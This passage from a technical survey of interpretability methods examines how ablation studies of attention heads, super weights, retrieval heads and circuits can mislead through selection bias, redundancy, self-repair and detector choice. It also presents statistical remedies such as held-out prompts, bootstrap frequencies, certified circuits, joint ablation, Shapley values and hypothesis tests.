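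$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_c \hat{\Delta}_c\big] = \sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \cdot 32\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{31}\,dz \approx 2.07\,\sigma,$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $z$ and $\Phi$ is the share of the curve below $z$. With a standard error of 2 points, the average is about 4.1 points. A 32-layer model would therefore yield 32 "detected" heads with an average drop of 4.1 points, although none of them does anything for the task.

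A standard error of 2 points is realistic, since 200 prompts give that error if an ablation changes the verdict on 8% of them, with as many answers turning right as wrong. A global ranking has the same bias. The largest of all 1,024 estimates would average about 6.5 points, but there would be one false detection instead of 32.

Real effects don't remove the problem when they are close together. Suppose two heads have true effects of 5 and 4 points, each measured with an independent error of 2 points. The difference between the estimates has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2} = 2.83$, so the chance that the weaker head comes first is

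$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{1}{2.83}\right) = 0.36.$$

The selected head's estimated effect averages 5.7 points, but its true effect averages only 4.6 because the weaker head is selected in 36% of experiments.

### When heads share their errors

Experimenters normally test every head on the same prompts, so the errors in their estimates are correlated. If the sample happens to contain many prompts that are easy to disrupt, most estimates will be too high. Every head is also compared with the same intact run, whose score varies by chance under sampled decoding. If that run scores 3 points above the intact model's average, all 1,024 estimated effects will be 3 points too large.

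An error that affects all heads equally cannot change which one ranks first. If the errors of any two heads have correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of the difference between two estimates is $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$, and the expected maximum of 32 null effects is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$.

| Correlation between errors | Average largest estimate among 32 null heads | Chance that the 4-point head beats the 5-point head |
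|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1 points | 36% |
| 0.5 | 2.9 points | 31% |
| 0.8 | 1.9 points | 21% |

Using the same prompts for every head therefore makes the ranking more reliable, but not the reported effect sizes, because each of them still contains the shared error. At a correlation of 0.8, the shared error alone has a standard deviation of 1.8 points.

The errors in two heads' estimates can also run in opposite directions. If the first head matters for one template and the second for another, a sample with too many prompts from the first template raises the first head's estimate and lowers the second's. At a correlation of −0.5 between the errors, the weaker head ranks first 39% of the time. To account for the correlation, experimenters can subtract one head's effect from the other's on each prompt and calculate the standard error of those differences.

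### Measuring the winner again

New prompts remove the bias in the reported size. The errors on the held-out set are independent of the errors that decided the choice, so for whichever head $\hat{c}$ the discovery set led to,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{\Delta}^{\text{held-out}}_{\hat{c}} \,\big|\, \hat{c}\,\big] = \Delta_{\hat{c}}.$$

In the layer of 32 null heads, the top head's average effect falls from 4.1 points on the discovery prompts to zero on the held-out prompts. In the two-head example, it falls from 5.7 to 4.6. Brain-imaging researchers call the mistake of selecting and measuring on the same data "circular analysis" or "double dipping".

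The second measurement covers only the 32 chosen heads, so with equal numbers of prompts it adds about 3% to the computation needed to ablate all 1,024. Prompts may be harder to find than computing time. If only 200 exist, splitting them in half raises the standard error from 2 points to 2.8 on each half, and the weaker head is then chosen 40% of the time instead of 36%.

Held-out prompts give an unbiased estimate of the selected 4-point head's effect, but they don't show that a 5-point head came second. They also work only once, because an experimenter who switches to the runner-up after a weak held-out result has used them to select a head. Near-copies of the discovery prompts don't count as new, because they share the same errors. The bias was probably small in Huang's study, where the two halves ranked the heads almost identically, but an experimenter can't know that before comparing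 the halves.

### Super weights: a stable core and a changing remainder

The search for super weights shows how far a single measurement can go. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a method that needs only one run of the model. It looks at the down-projection, the last matrix in an MLP block, which turns the block's internal numbers $x$ into its output $y$. Graphcore Research's *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, a summary of the paper under the same title, explains the idea. Each output number is a sum of many products, but in a few places a single product dominates:

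$$y_j = \sum_m W_{jm}\,x_m \approx W_{jm^*}\,x_{m^*}.$$

An enormous output $y_j$ and an enormous input $x_{m^*}$ therefore identify one weight, $W_{jm^*}$. The original procedure removes such weights until the output shrinks.

Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, describes the rule in the published code. A layer has a candidate if both the input and the output of its down-projection contain a value above 50. The experimenter then sets the candidate weight to zero and checks whether the model breaks. Because a super weight must pass both tests, a layer can have none.

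Both steps mattered when Wesel applied the method to mixture-of-experts models, which divide each MLP block into many small networks (experts) and use only a few of them for each token. Some large values appeared with the code's demonstration prompt, a sentence about Apple, but not in the average over 100 varied prompts. Every model had candidates that would have been reported as super weights without the ablation, but removing them stopped only Qwen3-MoE from writing coherently.

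In Qwen3-MoE, the three weights that mattered were in three experts, one each in layers 1, 2 and 3. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had already found that removing three of the model's 6,144 experts makes it produce repetitive text, and Wesel identified them as the same three. Keeping the top expert in each of the 48 layers could find all three, but it would also select 45 experts that don't belong among them.

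In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) tested how much the result depends on the input. They ran OLMo-1B on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and recorded which down-projection weights produced the largest spikes on each passage.

| Share of passages in which a weight was selected | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| 100% | 9 |
| 50% to 63% | 4 |
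| 20% to 50% | 11 |
| Under 20% | 34 |

The gap between 100% and 63% separates a stable core of nine weights from the rest. Testing any single passage would have identified all nine, but also several others, many of which would not have appeared with another passage. The set stopped changing after about 100 passages, a tenth of the number used, so 100 would have been enough to find the core.

The paper's methods section describes selection by the largest activation spikes, but its limitations section describes the consistency test as ranking weights by size. A weight's size doesn't depend on the input, so ranking by size alone would have produced 1,000 identical lists. That doesn't match the counts, so the selection must also have depended on activations.

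Adding up the frequencies gives an average list length of between 13 and 24 weights per passage, so the core made up roughly 40% to 70% of a typical list. Picking one weight from each of OLMo-1B's 16 layers would give lists of 16, which fits that average. If the lists were made this way, nine layers had the same top weight every time, and the picks from the other seven were spread over 49 weights, as one would expect if those seven had no clear winner.

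A weight can be selected every time without being important. Subramanian and colleagues treat the nine as critical, but their ablation on OLMo-1B removed only the two super weights on the published list. Removing those two raised perplexity from 13 to 47,951 and lowered accuracy on a set of four-choice science questions from 60.6% to 27.0%, close to guessing. The ablation didn't test the other weights in the core, which may just produce the largest spike in layers where no spike matters.

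The same researchers also selected weights by size, removing the two largest down-projection weights from each of five newer models. Perplexity and accuracy barely changed in any of them, even though the largest weights in one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, were bigger than those in OLMo-1B. They conclude that not every language model has super weights. But they did not search these five models for activation spikes, so the experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that size is a poor measure for finding super weights.

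### Retrieval heads: where a head looks

Researchers find retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in a long text, by hiding a short statement (the needle) in a long unrelated text (the haystack) and asking a question about it. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) describes the original detector, which gives a head credit when the token it attends to most is in the needle and is also the token the model writes next.

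This score also uses an argmax, but over tokens instead of heads. A head that puts 30% of its attention on the right word gets no credit for that step if it puts 31% on the first token of the text, while a head that puts only 5% on the right word gets full credit if every other token receives less.

*Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) used a simpler version. The needle was a passphrase of five random characters in a long passage from a book. A head's score was the share of samples in which its most-attended token lay anywhere in the needle, whether or not the model wrote that token next. Bayram counted every head with a score above 0.1 as a retrieval head and found 42 to 87 in each of four models.

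OLMo-2-7B has 87 of these heads. Removing all of them reduced the share of passphrases recalled from 100% to zero. Removing 87 other heads chosen at random had no effect. The model has 32 layers, so keeping only the top head in each would have missed at least 55 of the 87.

Testing too few heads can hide a real effect. In another test, Bayram disabled only the numbers that each retrieval head uses to compare positions that are far apart. In Qwen2.5-14B, doing this to the top 30% of detected heads lowered recall by 4.5 points, compared with 58.5 points for the top half and 97.5 points for all 101 heads. In Mistral 7B, recall fell by half a point when the test covered the top 31% of detected heads and by 69 points when it covered all of them. A researcher who had fixed $k$ at 30 for all models would have concluded that Mistral did not use these numbers for retrieval.

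The top heads also depended on the choice of detector. Bayram compared the simple score with a stricter copy score, which is calculated by feeding the model the correct answer and measuring attention from the answer's tokens back to the needle. On OLMo-2-7B, the two rankings of heads had a correlation of only 0.54. The lists of top heads had a Jaccard index of 0.47 on that model and 0.22 on Qwen2.5-7B. If the two lists were equally long, they shared about 64% of their heads on OLMo-2-7B and 36% on Qwen2.5-7B.

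Heads that a detector misses can also end up in the control group. As a control, Bayram disabled the same numbers of Mistral heads that the simple score had classed as non-retrieval heads. Recall should have stayed at 100%, but it fell to zero in one run and 58.5% in another. When the copy score defined the two groups, disabling the control heads left recall at 100%, while disabling the retrieval heads reduced it to zero. The simple score had probably left some real retrieval heads among the controls. This comparison covers one seed and two models, but when disabling a control group does unexpected damage, the detector may have missed relevant heads.

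### Heads that retrieve meaning

Gema and colleagues have a more basic objection to the original detector, which is that literal matching tests only where a head reads. Attention weights determine where the head reads, but a separate step determines what it adds to the residual stream. Testing only the reading is enough when the model copies a word. When the model has to infer the answer from the text's meaning, a head may read one word and make the model more likely to output a different one.

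In one example, the answer is "Yuki", and two heads attend to the words "Eiffel Tower" in the needle. Head A gives them 30% of its attention, but its output has no effect on the logit of "Yuki". Head B gives them only 8%, but its output raises that logit by 1.3. A ranking by attention puts head A first. Literal matching gives neither head any credit, because the word the model writes is neither "Eiffel" nor "Tower".

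Their method, Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS), measures the output instead. For a head that gives attention $\alpha_j$ to position $j$, the contribution to the logit of the correct token $y$ is

$$\phi_j = \alpha_j \; \mathbf{u}_y^{\top} W_O\, \mathbf{v}_j,$$

where $\mathbf{v}_j$ is the information the head extracts at that position, $W_O$ is its slice of the output projection, and $\mathbf{u}_y$ is the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of $y$. The head's score is the total contribution from the needle minus the contribution from an average stretch of the same length elsewhere in the text:

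$$S = \sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{L}{N-L} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j.$$

Here $L$ is the length of the needle and $N$ is the length of the whole context. The subtraction removes heads that promote the answer regardless of which tokens they attend to. LOCOS then averages the score over the answer tokens of all trials the model answered correctly.

To test the ranking, they ablated the top heads on 800 held-out trials whose questions share few words with the needle. This ablation was milder than those described so far. It replaced each head's query, the vector that determines which tokens the head attends to, with an average query from 50 other trials. The head still processed the current text, but its query no longer depended on the question. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, scored by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale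 from 0 to 1.

| Heads ablated | Top 5 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.401 | 0.401 |
| Literal matching | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |

Ablating random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. Ablating the top 50 LOCOS heads brought the score close to zero in four of the other five models as well, and to 0.077 in the fifth, Qwen3-32B.

Losing support for the correct token was not enough to cause the collapse. LOCOS selects heads that raise the correct answer's logit, so removing them is bound to lower it, and the result could be circular. To check this, Gema and colleagues also ablated the heads with the most negative scores, which raise the same logit mainly from text outside the needle. Removing these heads hardly changed the model's answers.

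Measuring the output explains only part of LOCOS's advantage. A variant that used attention alone, but made the same comparison between the needle and the rest of the text, lowered the score on Qwen3-8B to 0.148 with 50 heads ablated, about halfway between the results for literal matching and the full method. On Gemma-3-27B, the variant did better than LOCOS, lowering the score to 0.118 with 20 heads ablated, compared with 0.369 for the full method.

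LOCOS also did not find a separate class of heads for meaning. In five of the six models, removing its top heads also damaged literal copying, though less. On two further sets of questions about long texts, removing the LOCOS heads caused the largest drop in only six of twelve model-test combinations. On one set, MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, removing the heads found by literal matching did more damage in both Gemma models and in OLMo-3.1. Literal matching misses some heads that retrieve meaning, and LOCOS evidently misses others. LOCOS counts only a head's direct effect on the logits, so it can overlook heads that work through later layers.

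The top-ranked LOCOS heads are also not necessarily the most important ones individually. The top ten heads from activation patching included only two of the LOCOS top ten on Qwen3-8B and three on Gemma-3-12B. Based on these results, the researchers described the selected heads as a group that matters collectively. An experimenter who kept only the first head on either list would have no basis for calling it the retrieval head.

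### Counting how often a component wins

An experimenter can measure how stable a choice is by repeating it on resampled data. Each repetition draws a bootstrap sample of the prompts, recalculates every head's average effect, and applies the same rule to select heads. After 1,000 repetitions, a head's selection frequency is the fraction of repetitions that selected it. This takes no further runs of the model if the ablation results for each prompt were saved, which for 1,024 heads and 200 prompts means about 205,000 numbers.

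A head selected in 99% of the bootstrap samples is a secure choice for prompts of that kind. If two heads are selected in 60% and 38% of the samples, they are close, and readers can't tell this from a report that names only the first. Middling frequencies can overstate how reliable the winner is, because every bootstrap sample reuses the prompts on which it originally came first. In the layer of 32 null heads, the original winner would come first again in roughly 30% of the bootstrap samples, but with new prompts it would have a 3% chance, the same as any other head.

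The rule picks one head per layer in every bootstrap sample, so the selection frequencies in each layer add up to 100% even where no head matters. If the rule also requires a minimum effect, a sample can end with no head selected.

### Reporting every head that could be the best

Another remedy is to report every head that cannot be statistically distinguished from the leader. For each head, the experimenter calculates the difference from the leader on every prompt and keeps the head if the confidence interval for the average difference includes zero. This also requires no new model runs, but the intervals have to be wider than usual because many heads are compared and the leader was chosen for its high estimate.

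Keeping a set gives a less tidy answer than keeping one head. In the two-head example, both heads will usually stay in the set. In the layer of 32 null heads, with independent errors of 2 points, ordinary 95% intervals would keep about 24. A set that large means that the experiment did not identify a head. The experimenter must also check that the top head's effect is larger than zero and larger than that of the controls, because one head will rank first even if all of them are equally useless.

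### Leaving borderline cases undecided

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn selection frequencies into a rule with three outcomes. Their method works with any program that searches for circuits. It deletes a random part of the dataset, runs the search on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. If $p_u$ is the probability that the search includes component $u$, and $\tau$ is a threshold such as 0.95, then

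$$\text{decision for } u = \begin{cases} \text{in} & \text{if } p_u > \tau, \\ \text{out} & \text{if } 1 - p_u > \tau, \\ \text{undecided} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The method estimates $p_u$ from the 1,000 runs and allows for sampling error, so each decision holds with 99.9% confidence. It also guarantees that an "in" or "out" decision would survive a limited number of changes to the dataset, where a change adds, removes or replaces one example. If each example has a probability $p_{\text{del}}$ of deletion, that number is

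$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor.$$

With the main settings for image models, $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, the guarantee covers a single change. Covering 59 changes at the same threshold requires deleting about 99% of the examples each time, which is practical only with a large dataset.

Most of the experiments used image classifiers, but Anani and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small. On the "Mary and John" task, the certified circuit had 58% fewer connections than the ordinary one and still answered every prompt correctly. On the later-year task, it had 75% fewer connections. They tuned the settings for each language task and reported the best configuration, so the winner's curse may have inflated these reductions too.

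The 1,000 searches took only about 2.4 times as much compute as one, because the program stores each example's results and reuses them. A search that has to run the model again for each subset, such as a greedy search, would not save compute this way.

A certified decision is stable, but it may still be wrong. If a search selects the same useless head on every subset, the method certifies that head. The method can also leave out useful heads when they nearly tie. Suppose the search keeps one head per layer, and two important heads are selected on 64% and 36% of subsets. Neither reaches 95%, so both are undecided and the certified circuit omits them. The original rule would have omitted only one. An experimenter who uses this method should therefore list the undecided components alongside the circuit and ablate them too.

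## What does ablating one component at a time miss?

The effect of ablating a head depends on which other heads are still working. If a second head does the same job, ablating either one alone may not reduce performance. If two heads work only as a pair, ablating either one does as much damage as ablating both, so each appears to be responsible for the whole ability. Adding prompts or seeds makes these measurements more precise but doesn't correct either error.

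### Two heads, alone and together

Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly, but only 20% after an experimenter ablates two of its heads together. The single ablations could come out in two very different ways:

| Heads ablated | Accuracy if either head suffices | Accuracy if the model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| First | 80% | 20% |
| Second | 80% | 20% |
| Both | 20% | 20% |

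If either head is enough on its own, ablating one doesn't change the score, but ablating both lowers it by 60 points. A ranking by single effects would put both heads at the bottom. If the model needs both heads, ablating either one lowers the score by 60 points, and so does ablating both. The single effects then add up to 120 points, twice the total loss, so an experimenter can't treat them as shares of it.

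Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found in GPT-2 small a pattern like the first one. They used "Mary and John" prompts that the model always gets right, and zeroed three edges: from the input to the first MLP block, from that block to head 7 of layer 10, and from that head to the output. Removing any one edge left accuracy at 99.8% or 99.9%, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Removing the last two edges lowered accuracy by 0.1 and 0.2 points separately, and by 68.4 points together.

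This case is less simple than the invented one. The three edges lie one after another on a single path, so cutting any one of them breaks the path. The rest of the model can evidently compensate for one cut but not for two. Guessing between the two names would give 50%, so at 31% the model favours the wrong name, which means the double cut does more than remove information.

### The order of removal

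Suppose a model can do a task with either of two heads. A greedy search removes one head at a time and puts it back if accuracy falls by more than a point. Removing the first head doesn't lower accuracy, so it stays out. Removing the second as well lowers accuracy by 60 points, so the search puts it back and ends with only the second head. If the search had started with the second head, it would have ended with only the first. The two results share no heads, so their Jaccard index is zero, even though the model and prompts are the same.

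A search that starts with both heads off and adds whichever one helps will miss both if they help only when both are on. Adding either one alone gains nothing, so the search stops.

ACDC, an automated circuit search from 2023, removes edges this way. It works backwards from the output and removes an edge if doing so changes the KL divergence from the intact model by less than a threshold. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and have no natural order, so ACDC visits them by number. Chen and colleagues shuffled that order within each layer and kept the model, task and threshold the same.

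The circuits changed with the order. With counterfactual values as replacements, they had 353 edges on average, and 174 edges appeared in all of them. With zeros, they had 2,195 edges on average, but only 302 appeared in all of them. Average accuracy was 90.8% with counterfactual values and 87.5% with zeros, so no order was obviously wrong.

Edge attribution patching scores all edges at once, so it has no order of removal, but its circuits too changed with the sample of prompts. Chen and colleagues replaced only the names, for example "John and Mary" with "Alice and Bob", and got different circuits, which overlapped less as the method kept more edges. The circuits also did the task poorly, so the result is better evidence about the method than about the model.

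### Different circuits for the same task

Chen and colleagues also searched deliberately for different circuits by penalising edges already chosen in earlier runs. Two circuits for the "Mary and John" task, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each reached 100% accuracy with every other edge set to zero. They shared 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.041. Two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges, though Chen and colleagues call such overlaps close to chance. Without the penalty, two runs that differed only in random seed produced circuits with an index of 0.185.

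When the researchers removed either of the two circuits and kept everything else, accuracy fell to about 46%, even though the remainder contained almost all of the other circuit. The circuits therefore don't back each other up as the two heads in the first example do. The few shared edges may be essential, or the thousands of extra edges may interfere.

Chen and colleagues argue that both circuits are active in normal operation, unlike backups that start working only after damage. Their test doesn't settle this, because running a circuit with all other edges zeroed shows what it can do alone, which may differ from what it contributes to the intact model.

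### The Hydra effect

Researchers had already found backup components in GPT-2 small that respond to damage. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this response in a larger model in *The Hydra Effect*. They used a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated whole attention layers and MLP blocks rather than single heads.

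They measured each layer's importance in two ways, both based on the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first. For the direct effect, they converted the layer's output directly into logits with the model's final matrix. For the ablation effect, they used resample ablation, replacing the layer's output with values from 15 other prompts.

For most layers and prompts, the ablation effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because removing a layer also removes its output from the input to later layers. Outside the last layers, the two measures were only weakly correlated, so they would have ranked the layers quite differently.

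To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer and then remeasured the direct effect of every later layer. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. The late MLP blocks, which lowered the leading token's logit in the intact model, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, a layer with a direct effect of 2 logits would have an ablation effect of only 0.6.

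One earlier explanation was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages spare capacity. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general cause.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the finding to single heads, several model families and ordinary text. The repair was partial, and its size varied widely between prompts. On some prompts, the later components added more than the head had contributed, so ablation would make a helpful head appear harmful.

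Researchers have identified two mechanisms that can partly compensate for an ablation. One is the model's final normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model computes the logits. When an ablation shrinks the stream, this step enlarges everything that is left. The other is a small set of neurons whose response to the ablation offsets part of what was lost.

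### Backups and counterweights

The changes in the late MLP blocks suggest that some apparent repair involves no replacement at all. McGrath and colleagues illustrated this with a small equation. Let $u$ be a signal in the input, let $x$ be a component's output, which equals $u$ in the intact model, and let $f$ be the response of a later component. The model's output is

$$y = x + f(x,u).$$

A backup gives $f = 0$ while $x = u$, and $f = u$ once the experimenter sets $x$ to zero, so the output is $u$ in both runs. An eraser always gives $f = -x$, so the output is zero in both runs. The ablation effect is zero in both cases, although the backup replaces the lost signal and the eraser had cancelled the signal before the ablation.

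When a later component erases part of a head's output, ablating the head can look as if it triggers partial repair. Suppose a head adds 3 logits and a later component always subtracts 30% of what the head adds. Ablating the head lowers their combined contribution from 2.1 logits to zero, so the ablation effect is 2.1 logits, while the head's direct effect is 3. The difference of 0.9 logits looks like repair, although the later component follows the same rule before and after the ablation.

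Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this explains self-repair in general. They call such components counterweights and describe the response of a unit $r$ by a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose of the intervention and $\gamma_r$ is a gain that the unit already has before any ablation. They tested one model each from the Gemma, Qwen, LLaMA and Mistral families on a task of judging facts, and 68 of 81 downstream directions followed the line. In GPT-2 small's "Mary and John" circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed it, and all seven were counterweights.

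A straight line alone would not rule out backups, because a backup that adds exactly what is missing, $f = u - x$, also responds in proportion to the dose. The argument depends on showing that the component was already counteracting the signal in the intact model.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), a study of compression, separates the two kinds of response in GPT-2 XL (2019). Ablating the ten highest-ranked retrieval heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.32 came from heads that normally suppress the answer and now suppressed it less. The remaining heads and MLP blocks added 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for the final normalisation. The 0.51 is a net figure, so part of it may also come from components not already known to be suppressors that suppressed the answer less.

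The study also tested a milder form of damage in Pythia-410M, deliberately poor rounding of the top retrieval heads' weights to 4 bits. The rest of the model again made up for part of the loss.

### An effect spread over many heads

*Deneb-Vritra* shows that single ablations can reveal little about a strong behaviour. It examines Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses among options, each with a name and a description. The researchers moved the names onto the wrong descriptions and counted how often the model still chose the option with the correct name. One version of the model took this shortcut on 66.9% of 320 questions.

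None of the model's 448 heads was responsible for the shortcut alone. The largest effect of any head was 8.8 points, or seven of the 80 questions used for that measurement, and this is probably an overestimate because it was selected as the largest of 448 estimates. The study also reports that the top ten heads account for 29% of the sum of all the heads' individual effects, which doesn't mean they account for 29% of the shortcut.

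The researchers then blocked specific connections instead of removing heads. Laya reads each option's score at a marker token in front of the option. Blocking attention from the markers to the names in a single layer lowered the shortcut by at most 41.2 points (layer 16). Blocking it in layers 14 to 17 together lowered the shortcut by 50.7 points, to 16.2%, and left accuracy on the original questions at 90%.

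Yet removing all 16 heads of layer 16 did not lower the shortcut by even five points. In that layer, the markers receive information from both the name and the description, which push the decision in opposite directions on these questions. Removing the whole layer removes both influences, so the effects can largely cancel out. An experimenter who ablated only whole layers would have missed the layer where blocking a single kind of connection mattered most.

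### Removing components together

The simplest remedy is joint ablation, in which the experimenter removes a group of components at once. Cumulative ablation repeats this for the top head, the top three, the top five and so on. *Deneb-Vritra* ranked the heads on two types of question and measured the shortcut on two others:

| Removed | Shortcut on held-out types | Accuracy with original names |
|---|---|---|
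| Nothing | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| Top 10 heads | 66.9% | 87.5% |
| Top 40 heads | 40.6% | 74.7% |
| Top 80 heads | 29.4% | 41.9% |
| 80 random heads (average of five sets) | 66.8% | 85.2% |
| Marker-to-name attention, layers 14–17 | 19.4% | 90.0% |

Removing 80 top-ranked heads reduced the shortcut far more than removing 80 random ones, so these heads matter as a group. It also cut the model's ordinary accuracy by more than half, so part of the reduction may come from general damage. Blocking the marker-to-name connections reduced the shortcut further, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. That experiment required a specific hypothesis about where the information travels, whereas cumulative ablation requires only a ranking of the heads.

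If the ranking comes from single ablations, two heads that can replace each other both have an effect of zero, so they would enter the cumulative ablation late or never. The experimenter can look for such heads with little compute by removing one head, checking which later components increase their direct effect, as McGrath and colleagues did for layers, and then removing those components as well.

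### Interactions between pairs

A pairwise interaction compares the joint effect with the sum of the single effects:

$$I_{ab} = \Delta_{ab} - \Delta_a - \Delta_b.$$

The interaction is 60 − 0 − 0 = 60 points if either head suffices, and 60 − 60 − 60 = −60 points if the model needs both. Zero means that the single effects add up to the joint effect. Measuring the gain from switching components on, instead of the loss from ablating them, reverses the sign. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which applies such a measure to the inputs of robot-control models, treats a negative value as a sign of redundancy. It also averages the interaction over many random sets of other inputs, because the way two parts interact can depend on what else is present.

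The compute needed to ablate every pair of heads rises quickly with the number of heads. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs and Llama 3.1 8B has 523,776. Ablating pairs also misses redundancy among larger groups. If any one of three heads suffices, removing any two has no effect, so every pairwise interaction is zero.

### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the whole effect among the components. Imagine switching the heads on one at a time in a random order and crediting each with the improvement it brings. A head's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) uses this average to explain a classifier built on measurements of attention heads. For $m$ heads and a score $V$, it is

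$$\phi_h = \frac{1}{m!}\sum_{\pi}\big[V(P_h^{\pi} \cup \{h\}) - V(P_h^{\pi})\big],$$

where $P_h^{\pi}$ is the set of heads that come before $h$ in order $\pi$.

In the two-head example, if either head suffices, whichever head is switched on first adds 60 points and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a value of 30. If the model needs both heads, the first adds nothing and the second adds 60, so each value is again 30. The values always add up to the whole effect, unlike the effects of single ablations, but they are the same in both cases. An experimenter who wants to know whether one of the heads can be removed also needs to measure the interaction between them.

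Exact values require the score of every possible subset of heads, and just 20 heads have more than a million subsets. Researchers therefore sample orders at random, and each order takes one evaluation per head. For the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B, 100 orders take about 102,400 evaluations. Most of these evaluations run the model with many heads missing, which makes every problem with replacement values worse.

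Another shortcut keeps only the single and pairwise terms. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses it to choose heads for pruning, though it calculates the terms from the variety of the heads' attention patterns and not from ablations. With ablation scores, the shortcut can fail badly. Suppose any one of three heads is enough to gain 60 points. Each head alone is worth 60, and each pair has a term of 60 − 60 − 60 = −60. The shortened formula gives every head

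$$60 + \tfrac{1}{2}(-60 - 60) = 0,$$

whereas the full Shapley value is 20. A pruning rule that removes the heads with the lowest values could remove all three.

### Learned gates

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) search over all heads at once in *Causal Head Gating*. They multiply each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and use gradient descent to adjust the gates so that the model predicts the right text as well as possible. The model's weights stay fixed. With one gate per head, this takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters.

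A head's gate might stay near 1 because closing it makes no difference. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates twice from the same starting point, once with a slight pressure towards 1 and once towards 0. If a gate stays open both times, the head helps the task. If it closes both times, the head interferes, and if it moves with the pressure each time, the head is irrelevant.

In the example where either head suffices, pressure towards 0 should close one gate and leave the other open. One of two equally useful heads would then count as irrelevant, and another run could reverse their roles. When Nam and colleagues repeated the fitting with ten seeds on a syntax task, only 1.4% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B counted as helpful in every run, but 68.5% did in at least one. For mathematics, the figures were 25.3% and 75.0%.

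They conclude that the models contain several small groups of heads, each sufficient on its own, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. Some of the variation may also come from the fitting procedure stopping at different imperfect solutions. The gates don't show what any head computes. Closing a gate also zero-ablates its head, which can overstate the head's importance.

### Testing a circuit for spare and missing parts

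Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turn these concerns into statistical tests for a finished circuit $C$. Their minimality test looks for unnecessary edges. It measures how much the circuit's score $s$ changes when the experimenter removes an edge $e$:

$$\delta(e, C) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,s(C) - s(C \setminus e)\,\big|.$$

Taking the absolute value on each prompt prevents gains and losses from cancelling out. To decide whether the change is small, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record the change. They repeat this many times. If removing $e$ causes no more change than removing such an edge, they label $e$ unnecessary. Testing many edges creates false alarms, so they divide the significance level by the number of edges. With 100 edges and an overall level of 0.05, each edge needs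 a p-value of 0.0005 or lower.

If a circuit contains two heads and either one is enough, the test can label the edges of both unnecessary, because it removes only one edge at a time. One of the heads is indeed superfluous, but deleting every labelled edge would break the circuit. Experimenters should instead delete one labelled edge and test again, although the result then depends once more on the order of deletion.

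If the circuit contains only one of the two heads, it still passes the minimality test. The independence test can detect the missing head by removing the whole circuit and checking whether the remaining model's scores are still related to the intact model's scores across prompts. A spare head left outside the circuit would keep the two sets of scores related. A third test, for equivalence, checks whether the circuit and the full model outperform each other about equally often.

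Shi and colleagues tested six published circuits. The two that programmers had built into a model by hand behaved as expected. None of the four that researchers had found in trained models passed all three tests, although the circuit for continuing repeated text passed two. In two circuits, they could remove 20% of the edges with little effect on how well the circuit matched the model. A circuit passes each test when the data don't show a violation, so almost any circuit will pass a test with too few prompts.

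### What a zero effect means

When ablating a single component has no effect, the model can do without that component's information on those prompts, as long as everything else stays in place. The confidence interval limits how large an effect the experiment could have missed. This is the relevant result for someone who wants to prune exactly one head, whether or not another component compensates.

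Finding no ablation effect doesn't show that a component is idle in the intact model. Another head may take over when it is ablated (a backup), another component may already cancel its effect (a counterweight), or it may make two contributions that offset each other. Kadem and Zheng add that a head can look redundant because another head suppresses it. Measuring the component's direct effect helps to narrow down the explanation. A large direct effect with no ablation effect suggests a backup or a counterweight, and the contributions of later components in the intact run help to tell which. A direct effect of zero is less informative, because a head can work entirely through later layers or start contributing only when another head fails.

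Even if removing any one of 50 heads has no effect, removing all 50 could still ruin the model, so anyone who plans to remove them together has to test them together.

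## How many prompts, samples and runs are needed?

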